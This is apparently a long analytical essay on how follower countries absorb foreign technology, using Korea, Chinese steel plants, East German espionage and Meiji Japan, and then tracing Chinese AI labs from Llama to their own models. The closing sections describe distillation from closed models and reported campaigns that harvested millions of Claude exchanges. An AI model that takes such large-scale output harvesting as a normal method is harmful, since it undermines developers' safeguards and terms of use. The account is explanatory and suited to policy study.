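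The economists used 8,346 technology contracts from 1970 to 1993 to test whether copying benefits a firm most when it is far behind. They compared each Korean firm's productivity with that of the foreign leader in its industry. Depending on the method, a buyer 10% closer to the leader had about 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points less productivity growth over the five years after the contract, and paid about 1.1% to 4.4% more in fixed fees. Firms that took out patents showed no such pattern, so the return on their own research didn't shrink as they caught up.

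Technology also spread to firms that hadn't bought it. Choi and Shim paired 213 foreign companies that sold technology to Korea with similar companies that hadn't. Eleven years later, Korean firms that had never signed a contract were about ten percentage points more likely to cite the sellers' patents than the patents of the similar companies. This is a reason to subsidise copying, since the buyer pays for knowledge that other Korean firms will also gain.

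The economists simulated Korea's economy with different subsidies and the same budget. In the 2024 version, the actual mix raised Korean welfare by 4.3% compared with no subsidies. Spending everything on foreign technology would have raised it by 2.7%, and spending everything on domestic research by 3.5%. The best timing gave 5.3%. In the latest version, the gain from the actual policy is 6.2%, and in Shim (2023), a doctoral thesis, it is 5%. These figures come from models, and the estimated ideal date for switching has moved by almost two decades. But if the 2024 figures are roughly right, a government loses fairly little by switching at the wrong time, and more by funding only foreign technology or only domestic research.

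In *Industrialization and the Big Push*, Choi and Shim study the 1970s, when the state guaranteed cheap foreign loans for heavy industry. Companies that buy technology are probably better run than those that don't, so a simple comparison would overstate the technology's benefits. To avoid this, they took Korean firms whose foreign suppliers had cancelled contracts for their own reasons, such as bankruptcy or a change of management, and matched them with similar firms whose deals went ahead. Seven years later, the firms that got the technology had 61% higher sales. The sample is small, with 38 matches, and the estimated 101% gain in productivity seems too large to take literally. The study is still better evidence than a company history, because the firms that missed out had also tried to buy technology.

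### How special was Korea?

South Korea was an American ally with access to the world's richest market, which many followers don't have. When Choi and Shim held foreign demand at its initial level during the 1970s, the effect of the subsidies fell by 15%, and holding tariffs at their initial level reduced it by 5%. Market access helped, but most of the effect didn't depend on its growth. The test doesn't show how Korea would have fared without the American market at all. Hyundai, at least, had begun exporting to other countries.

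A second objection is that Korea never stopped depending on Japan. Japanese firms supplied 57% of Korea's technology contracts in the 1970s and early 1980s, and they still accounted for 57.5% of the car industry's technical agreements in 1992. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and display screens. Samsung had led the world in memory chips for years by then, but it couldn't make them without Japanese materials. Production continued, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but the dispute frightened Korean companies and the government into paying for domestic substitutes. A country that pretrains its own models on imported chips would depend on foreign suppliers in the same way.

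The gains were also narrow. More than 70% of Korean research spending goes to a small group of manufacturing industries, and services and small firms benefit little, according to *South Korean Policy in the Trump and China Era* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF.

The hardest objection to answer is that people study Korea because it succeeded. Kim acknowledges that most developing countries that tried to industrialise made little progress. A review of Kim's book, *On Imitation to Innovation*, warns readers not to expect a clear-cut answer about how the Koreans managed it. Kim's explanation also depends heavily on how "aggressive" a firm was about learning, which is much easier to recognise after the learning has worked. Goldstar entered memory chips at about the same time as Samsung and ended up as part of Hyundai Electronics in the late 1990s. Daewoo Motor became independent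 of GM and then collapsed. Pugliese, a motor-industry journalist, describes five years of decline, three of them under administration, before GM returned to relaunch it. Daewoo's managers had gained control over their own designs by then, so control can't be enough for a firm to succeed. The cancelled contracts partly solve this problem for firms that bought technology. A similar list of Korean companies that tried to design their own engine or chip and gave up would be more useful, but much harder to compile.

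## What do studies of many plants and firms find?

Few countries have copied foreign technology on a large scale, and they differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Japan had competing firms, good chips and an American partner, and the Soviet Union lacked all three. Some economists have therefore compared many factories or industries that faced similar conditions. Choi and Shim did this with cancelled Korean contracts, but had only 38 matches. Three larger studies cover Chinese steel plants, East German industry and nineteenth-century Japan.

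### Steel plants with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", a set of industrial clusters worth about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. The steel clusters had 304 plants, planned as copies of Soviet ones. Each plant was to get modern Soviet machinery, and Soviet experts were to spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

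The machines and the experts arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment before it left the Soviet Union, and translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. The plants began work with old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, after the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped the shipments. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

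Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used the steel association's internal reports to follow all 304 plants until 2000. Their comparison is fair only if something close to luck decided what each plant received. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan suggest that it often did. Each was supposed to get a copy of the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd, but a fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before delivery. The experts trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who spent decades studying both countries' steel industries, visited in the early 1960s and saw systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", and the plant scrapped an enormous amount of its output.

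Steel plants that received machines without training gained only temporarily. For two years, they made no more steel than plants that had received nothing. After seven years they made 12% more, but the advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also received training made 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40, with about the same number of workers and amounts of coke and iron.

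The training gave plants production capability that the machines alone did not. The experts taught some routine skills, such as checking the chemistry of hot metal in two minutes instead of 50 and servicing a furnace before it broke down. They also encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories, which probably mattered more in the long run. By the late 1960s continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, had made the Soviet equipment obsolete. Trained plants were much more likely to adopt it, and according to historical records they also developed their own version of another new steelmaking process. Machines-only plants were no more likely to upgrade than plants that had received nothing.

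Training also helped the trained plants' suppliers and customers. They raised their output about 20% more than the suppliers and customers of machines-only plants, probably because the trained plants ran courses for engineers at related factories. Firms in the other industries of the 156 Projects showed a similar pattern in 1985 and between 1998 and 2013.

Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate production, but Giorcelli and Li argue that the figures are credible because the reports were for internal use and the state firms that bought the steel could check the quantities. The plants also looked alike in size, output and growth before the transfers. No plant received training without machines, so even with better data we couldn't tell how well the trained engineers would have done with the old Chinese equipment.

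The results for whole regions are less encouraging. Giorcelli and Li cite a 2022 study by Heblich and colleagues, who compared counties that hosted the projects with similar ones that did not. The host counties were well ahead in the 1980s but had lost their lead by 2010 because they had specialised too much and innovated less. This is consistent with the plant-level results, since a trained plant can outperform an untrained one while the region around it declines.

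### What East German spies were worth

East Germany obtained Western technology without the owners' consent or help. Its secret police, the Stasi, recruited informants in West Germany, many of them engineers. Between 1968 and 1989, the Stasi recorded nearly 190,000 pieces of scientific and technical information in a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, linked information from East German spying to productivity in different sectors of East and West German industry. Productivity is the output that the number of workers and the amount of equipment don't explain. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), implies that East German productivity in 1989 was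 about 35% of West Germany's. On that basis, it would have been about 30% without the spying, so the spying helped but left most of the gap in place.

The earlier version describes how Glitz and Meyersson tested whether a sector that received more information over three years, relative to its output, closed more of its gap with the West over the next three. To rule out the possibility that the Stasi had targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway, they looked separately at information from informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well later. They also used cases where a productive informant stopped reporting, for example after losing a job. Both methods gave estimates at least as large as the original.

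The gains were largest in sectors that were already close to the West German level. In the 2017 version, a given amount of information narrowed the gap about six times as much in the quarter of cases closest to West Germany as in the third-closest quarter. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet about two-thirds of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics, where East Germany was far behind. West Germany's lead in that sector grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, and they estimate it would have reached 562% without the spying.

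Most of the benefit came from a few very good pieces of information. In 1980 the Stasi began grading what it received, and the 2.8% of graded items that got its top grade had by far the largest effect. Items graded low in value seemed to help more than those graded "valuable", which is hard to explain and suggests that the grades or the estimates are unreliable.

The sceptics' best evidence is the effect on East Germany's own research. Each extra piece of information per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer patent applications per million euros over the next three years, compared with an average of 0.313. Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader", in remarks reprinted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site.

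Even so, East Germany seems to have gained more from spying than it lost by doing less research. In the 2017 simulation, the country would have done more research of its own without spies, but this would have made up for only about a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying. But the estimate uses patents to measure research, and East German patents barely predicted productivity growth in the same study. If patents were a poor measure, the simulation could have missed much of what the country gave up.

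One-megabit memory chips show the limits of stolen documents. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip, and informants delivered manufacturing information in 1988. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that East German espionage reached its limits in advanced computing, particularly with this chip. Samsung, which had bought its early designs openly, led the world in these chips within a few years.

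East German engineers did learn something from the stolen material. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, traced 25,218 East German inventors active in 1989–90, just before most of their employers closed or changed hands. Only 6.7% went on to patent in reunified Germany. The rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher in fields with substantially more espionage (one standard deviation). The effect is small, but it goes against the idea that imitation had ruined these people as inventors.

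More recent thefts also seem to have brought the thieves less than one might expect. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Chinese exports in the targeted sectors fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain over ten years. Publicly known cases may not be typical, however, since the most successful spies are presumably never caught.

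### Japan translates the Industrial Revolution

Much of the technical knowledge behind the Industrial Revolution was available in books and patents, but a Japanese mechanic in 1870 could not have read most of them. After the Meiji government took power in 1868, it paid for a huge effort to translate this knowledge into Japanese. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, treat this translation effort as a natural experiment.

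Juhász and colleagues compared countries and colonies in the late nineteenth century. They found that only those where people could get written technical knowledge in their own language shifted their comparative advantage (what they were relatively good at making) towards industries that could use the new technologies. In Japan the shift came only after the government's translation effort. An earlier version of the paper found that productivity grew faster in the industries that stood to benefit only once Japan had as much technical knowledge in its own language as Germany had in 1870. There seems to be a threshold below which a few translated manuals would have achieved little. According to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), an economics blog post about the paper, Japan went from exporting mainly raw materials to specialising in manufactured exports in less than fifteen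 years.

Comparing industries within Japan helps rule out the effects of reforms that benefited every industry equally, such as a more stable government, but it is less useful for ruling out reforms that favoured the same industries as the books did. The Meiji government also hired foreign engineers and imported machinery, presumably for industries that could use Western technology. Officials may also have translated books that companies in growing industries already wanted. The books probably mattered, but it is hard to say how much they would have helped without the engineers.

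This case is the closest of the three to an open release, because nobody had to steal the knowledge or persuade a supplier to share it. Juhász and colleagues suggest that the translation effort helps explain why Japan was the only non-Western country to industrialise successfully in that period. Other countries could have used the same foreign books, but most got little from them. The books were cheap to get, but someone had to pay to make the knowledge usable, and a private firm would have had little reason to do that for its competitors.

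### Distance from the frontier

The East German result seems to contradict the Korean one. Choi and Shim found that foreign technology helped firms most when they were far behind, while Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped most in sectors that were only slightly behind. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the Korean firms' suppliers provided blueprints or training, while East German engineers had to work out on their own whatever the informants' documents left out. That takes skill, and Gustafson's comparison of Soviet industries also suggested that the more skilled ones gained more from foreign technology.

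The Chinese plants fit this explanation, since they were very far behind in 1950 and gained a lot from technology that came with instruction. If it is right, a country far from the frontier should value teaching above almost anything else a rival could offer, while one close to it can do well with documents alone. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the three studies, though, because they measured different things in different economies.

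### Furnaces and model weights

Model weights resemble the Soviet furnaces more than the Japanese books, because the user gets a working product without instruction in how to build one. A good technical report is more like a translated book, though an incomplete one. The Chinese results therefore suggest that a country that only downloads models will benefit for as long as those models stay competitive. An open model might be out of date within a year, whereas a Soviet furnace stayed useful for a decade or more.

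The comparison has an important weakness, because the Chinese plants couldn't get new Soviet furnaces after 1960 and faced a Western embargo until at least 1978. A country that builds on open models can download a better one every few months, as long as developers keep releasing them. So the Chinese study is a better guide to what happens after a cut-off than while releases continue. When China opened up, the trained plants exported about a third more steel to the West than the machines-only plants. They also imported less equipment to replace what they had and more to add to it.

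Free copying also changes what a study like this can measure. Each furnace went to one plant, so Giorcelli and Li could compare plants that had one with plants that did not. If all 304 plants had received identical furnaces and no training, the same method would have found no effect, even if China had made much more steel. Anyone can download open weights, so however useful they are, they give a country little advantage over others that have them too, and any lead has to come from what its engineers can do with them.

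Teaching people to use a technology takes skilled staff and time, even when the technology itself can be copied for free. The Soviet foreign ministry counted only 5,092 technical personnel in China between 1952 and 1959, and the training at each plant was to take three years. An AI model might reduce the need for teachers in a way that a furnace couldn't, because it can explain how pretraining works, write the code and suggest why a run has failed. A follower with a strong open model may therefore be somewhat better off than the plants that received machines without training. But a model can pass on only what somebody has written down or what it can work out, and developers rarely publish their failed runs.

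## How did Chinese labs move from American open models to their own?

Meta released Llama in 2023 but did not send engineers to China to explain how to pretrain the next version. Chinese labs that downloaded it were in much the same position as the steel plants that received Soviet furnaces without Soviet experts. The plants' advantage faded, but by late 2026 the strongest open-weight model in the world came from a Chinese lab. This is probably largely because Chinese engineers already knew a lot about language models before Llama came out.

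### Starting from Llama

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese labs hurried to make their own models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, reports that many of them began with Llama's weights or its architecture. The developers of Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, for example, took Meta's weights and trained them further on Chinese text. Other labs borrowed only the architecture and pretrained new weights, which takes much more work.

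Outsiders often confused the two, as they did with Yi, a model from 01.AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded the company in 2023. That November, a developer found that Yi had the same structure as Llama except for two components that 01.AI had renamed, according to TechNode (2023), a Chinese technology news site. 01.AI replied that Yi drew on the industry's best public results. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, it told ehartford, the user who had complained, that it would switch to Llama's names.

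In February 2024 The New York Times presented Yi as evidence that Chinese AI depended on American technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit that makes open models, published a rebuttal pointing out that Llama 2 differed in only a few ways from the original Transformer, the neural-network design Google researchers published in 2017, and that Meta had invented none of the changes. Google researchers had published two of them. Another, a way of tracking how far apart two words are, came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021.

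Meta had kept back the things that were harder to replace. It disclosed almost nothing about Llama 2's training data and didn't release its training software, so 01.AI had to assemble its own English and Chinese text and build its own pretraining system. Making Yi therefore showed production capability, even though the model looked like a copy.

DeepSeek also began with a design like Llama's and trained the weights itself. Its parent was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI for trading. In DarkWaves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the new company's models had no direct connection with finance, but that many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI. The fund also had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants.

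### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's own design drew wide attention with its V2 model in May 2024, and V3 followed that December. Three of the design's changes show what a lab can gain by going beyond a borrowed architecture.

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A Transformer chooses each new token (a word or a piece of one) using the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing them every time, the computer stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and in a long conversation these can fill a chip's memory. Llama saves space by letting several parts of the network share the same numbers, a method from Google. DeepSeek's engineers instead trained the network to compress the numbers into a much shorter list, from which it can calculate what it needs.

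Mixture of experts reduces the calculation needed to process each token. Llama uses every weight to process every token. DeepSeek split much of V3 into small sub-networks called experts. At each layer, a router picks eight experts for each token, and a ninth, shared expert processes every token. Google and the French company Mistral had already built mixture-of-experts models, but DeepSeek used smaller experts and added the shared one.

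Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. Developers usually corrected this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek's software instead gives each expert an adjustment that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for the rest.

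The savings were large. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers, give these figures:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Memory per stored token (KB) | Training calculations per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 516 | 2,448 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 72 | 328 | 394 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 70 | 250 |

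For a document of 100,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 52 GB of memory for the stored numbers and V3 about 7 GB. Latent attention accounts for only part of this difference. A model stores these numbers separately for each layer, and the Llama model has 126 layers while V3 has 61. The Llama model needs about 3.6 times as much memory per layer as V3, and the rest of the difference comes from its extra layers.

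DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A model designed like Llama 3.1 405B needs almost ten times as many calculations per token, so training it on the same text at the same price would have cost more than $50 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Work of that kind made up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

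The third change, GRPO, reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. The usual method also trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers describe in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes this second model. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in four is right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. The right answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling.

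They tested this on a small model with 7 billion weights, built from DeepSeek's own earlier coding model. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. DeepSeek later used the same method for V3 and R1.

All three changes modified methods that other researchers had published, and V3 is still a Transformer. DeepSeek's versions were original in that nobody had published them before, but the company also depended heavily on the international literature.

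### What Liang said about copying

In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, the interviewer asked Liang why DeepSeek had redesigned its model when most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture and built applications. Liang thought copying was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch a product quickly, but DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so it had to get more out of limited resources. He estimated that Llama's structure was already two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running costs.

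Liang also estimated how much compute Chinese labs were wasting. Even the best Chinese work might need twice as much as the best foreign work because of its model structure and training methods, and twice as much again because it used data less efficiently, so it would need four times the compute for the same result. He couldn't see inside OpenAI, so these were guesses. If they were even roughly right, though, a lab with a limited supply of chips couldn't reach the frontier with a copied design, however well its engineers ran the training.

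Liang argued more broadly that "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever". People often said that China was a year or two behind the United States, but he thought the real difference was between originality and imitation. China's technology companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions. He thought this was because they lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for research, not because they were short of capital.

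The interviewer asked whether rivals would quickly copy latent attention, since DeepSeek had published it. Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, and that DeepSeek would keep its team and the know-how they had accumulated. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months getting it to work. A company that copies the published design saves those months, but its engineers don't gain the experience of developing it.

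The people who made V2 were mostly PhD students and recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, and none had returned from abroad. Korean carmakers, by contrast, had recruited experts from the United States. Liang hoped DeepSeek could train such experts itself.

Liang had an interest in making this argument, since talk of originality helps with recruitment and a founder who is paying for new architectures will naturally think that copying leads nowhere. But he made it before V3 and R1 existed, so he wasn't just explaining a success after the fact.

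### How far the change spread

Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four Chinese model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5), all of which included mixture-of-experts models by December 2025. They considered DeepSeek's version particularly effective. Moonshot followed DeepSeek most closely. Kimi K2 uses latent attention and much the same overall design as DeepSeek's V3, but has a trillion weights, 32 billion of which are used for each token. Moonshot used DeepSeek's work much as 01.AI had used Meta's.

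Chinese labs still found American models useful. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models made by training Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Adapting existing weights was cheaper than pretraining a range of small models.

Llama's popularity declined over the same period, and in September 2025 Qwen overtook it as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of newly uploaded derivative models were based on Chinese models.

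These figures measure use, much of it outside China. They are weak evidence that a country can make the next generation of models itself, since Llama was also popular while Meta was falling behind OpenAI. Test scores are a better guide. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four tests for each period and set the best result on each to 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek came much closer to the frontier with its own design than it could have by copying Llama 2 closely.

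Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major US policy events such as new chip controls, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, and forks of American ones by 0.012. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it was only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. Chinese models were also improving quickly at the time, which would have attracted programmers regardless of US policy. Chinese developers kept using American open models extensively as they took up domestic ones.

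### How large is the gap now?

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

More recent estimates of the lag are smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. He uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

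Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October, before it published the weights. Counting from that date, the gap between China and the United States was only 52 days. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024. By the same measure, DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* found instead that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, so the result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

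That comparison put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimated that they had always been 6 to 18 months behind. So a lag of two or three months on a published index could be several months longer in practice. Both American and Chinese labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

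China is ahead in open-weight models, so a Chinese lab that wanted to copy the best one today would copy another Chinese lab's. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind the closed frontier, which puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the labs could move on

Llama's release can't be the main explanation, because developers in other countries could download it too, and most countries that built on it still have no lab near the frontier. If Llama mattered a lot to China, it did so only in combination with something most other countries lacked.

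The most important of these advantages was probably skilled people. A Chinese company had published one component of Llama 2's design two years before Llama 2 came out. Researchers at Tsinghua University had published the GLM family of language models in 2022, and the company now called Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua. Meinhardt and colleagues credit the Chinese government's long-standing education policies and research funding for a deep pool of engineers, more and more of whom trained in China. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity.

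Competition also helped, although new models appeared so often that a company could reasonably follow others' work and concentrate on applications. When DeepSeek priced V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of what Llama 3 70B cost to run, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices. After that, a more efficient architecture was worth money even to a company that wasn't interested in general intelligence. More than a dozen Chinese organisations now release strong open models. Japan's computer factories also had a good deal of competition, unlike the Soviet Union's.

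Export controls seem to have influenced which problems the labs worked on. Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments. Its engineers designed V3 around the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the controls. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute after the 2022 controls. But such methods are useful to any lab, and Google was working on one of them, mixtures of experts, before the controls began. A shortage of chips also leaves less compute for the experiments that produce new designs, so the controls could have encouraged efficiency research and still slowed Chinese AI overall.

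Direct state support explains little of DeepSeek's rise. Meinhardt and colleagues think that the company received little or none before V3, and that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had made DeepSeek famous. The state's larger contribution was indirect, through universities and public computing centres.

### What if Meta had kept Llama closed?

Without Llama, Chinese labs would still have had the Transformer, the published improvements to it, and other open models, including EleutherAI's. Some labs were pretraining anyway. Alibaba launched the first version of Qwen on 11 April 2023, less than seven weeks after Meta announced the original Llama. Alibaba had almost certainly started before it saw Meta's model, given how long data collection and pretraining take. Some Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models, which they could have done without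 Llama.

EleutherAI therefore argues that Llama 2's weights didn't bring other teams any closer to a competitive model. EleutherAI releases open models and has reasons to play down their risks, but its account of the architecture is easy to check against the published papers.

But it probably understates how useful it is to know which combination works. Researchers had published dozens of possible improvements to the Transformer, and Meta's engineers had picked a handful and shown that they worked together at scale. A new lab that copied their selection could skip those experiments and use its chips and staff to work on data. Llama also gave developers a common standard, so any model with the same structure could run on software others had written. 01.AI has acknowledged that this saved it some of the effort of starting from scratch.

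Without Llama, Chinese labs would probably have lost some months in 2023, but probably not years, and the smaller labs would probably have lost the most. The main improvements in DeepSeek's V2 departed from Llama's design because Liang thought it was out of date. People who only fine-tuned models would have suffered more, since they needed somebody else's weights, and Llama's were the best available for a while.

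Llama's weaknesses may even have helped push Chinese labs to build their own models. In the growth model, a follower should switch from copying to innovation earlier if what it copies is behind the true frontier. Llama 2 was far behind OpenAI's models, so an ambitious lab had little to gain from copying it for long. If Meta had released a model as good as GPT-4 in 2023, more Chinese companies might have been content to adapt it.

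### Labs that stopped

Being able to pretrain didn't guarantee that a lab would carry on. Liang expected only two or three of the other six leading Chinese model start-ups to survive. In December 2025, Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, ranked 22 Chinese releases above the best American open model. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the food-delivery company Meituan. None came from 01.AI. Lee had said early that year that the company would stop training the largest models, and it moved into selling services based on DeepSeek's.

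01.AI had the skills to continue pretraining, so it presumably stopped because of the cost. DeepSeek didn't need customers or outside investors because its parent, High-Flyer, paid for everything, much as Samsung's other businesses covered its early losses on memory chips. But Moonshot and Z.ai kept pretraining with money from outside investors, so a rich parent helped but wasn't essential. DeepSeek's design, which made each new generation cheaper to train than a standard architecture would have, may have mattered as much.

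MiniMax wasn't among the five either, and it still trains its own models, so a company's absence from one leaderboard doesn't prove that it has given up.

Switching was much easier for developers who only fine-tuned. A team that adapted Llama in 2023 could adapt Qwen in 2025 and get a better product from the same kind of work. None of the leading Chinese labs seems to have started with fine-tuning and moved on to pretraining. Z.ai's founders and Alibaba were training language models before Llama was released, and DeepSeek trained its own weights from the beginning. Some of their engineers may have learned by adapting Llama elsewhere, but the labs themselves borrowed designs and did their own pretraining.

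## What happens to Chinese labs when American models and chips are cut off?

By 2026 the leading Chinese labs were pretraining their own models and could have managed without American weights. But several still relied on answers from closed American models such as Claude and on computing power from Nvidia chips. That year American companies made their models' answers harder to collect, and in November the US government restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. At least two Chinese labs have since slowed down, which gives a first rough indication of how much they depended on American products, and on which ones.

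### Learning from another model's answers

Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that labs use distillation mainly soon after pretraining, to start the student model on reasoning with help from a stronger teacher. Lambert knows the process first-hand from helping to build Olmo 3, a model with a fully open recipe.

The lab first collects problems, typically around a million, and Lambert thinks finding good ones is now often the hardest part. It gets the teacher model's answers, preferably with the written reasoning that led to them, and discards the bad answers. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, much as in pretraining on ordinary text. The student model learns useful habits, such as splitting a problem into steps, but it also learns the teacher's phrasing, which is why some Chinese models have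 introduced themselves as Claude.

A long stretch of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student attempts problems itself. This stage needs some successes, and the teacher's examples make them more likely. DeepSeek's GRPO method, for example, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so a student that gets every answer wrong learns nothing from that problem. If the teacher's examples have raised the student's success rate to one in ten, a group of sixteen answers will include a correct one about four times in five.

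The teacher can't do this second stage for the student, because reinforcement learning changes how likely the student is to repeat its own answers. The lab therefore has to generate those answers on its own chips, which takes up most of the computing, as Lambert explains in his Interconnects newsletter piece *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

A lab learns less from a closed service than from weights it has downloaded. Suppose the teacher model gives "rises" a 60% chance of being the next word, "increases" 30% and "falls" 1%. The service returns only "rises". A lab with the weights can see all the percentages, so its student model can learn that "increases" was a reasonable alternative and "falls" was a poor one. Distillation in its original technical sense, from 2015, used these percentages.

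Distilling an open model also differs legally from distilling a closed one. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised. The developer of a closed model can also hide the model's reasoning or withdraw the model, but neither is possible once a lab has the weights.

### Accusations and replies

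On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the activity involved coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the lab switched nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Hitachi and Mitsubishi had similarly rushed to respond when IBM announced a new operating system in 1981.

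None of the three labs had replied publicly when the news site TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

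The numbers then grew quickly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology and national security think tank SCSP, cites 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

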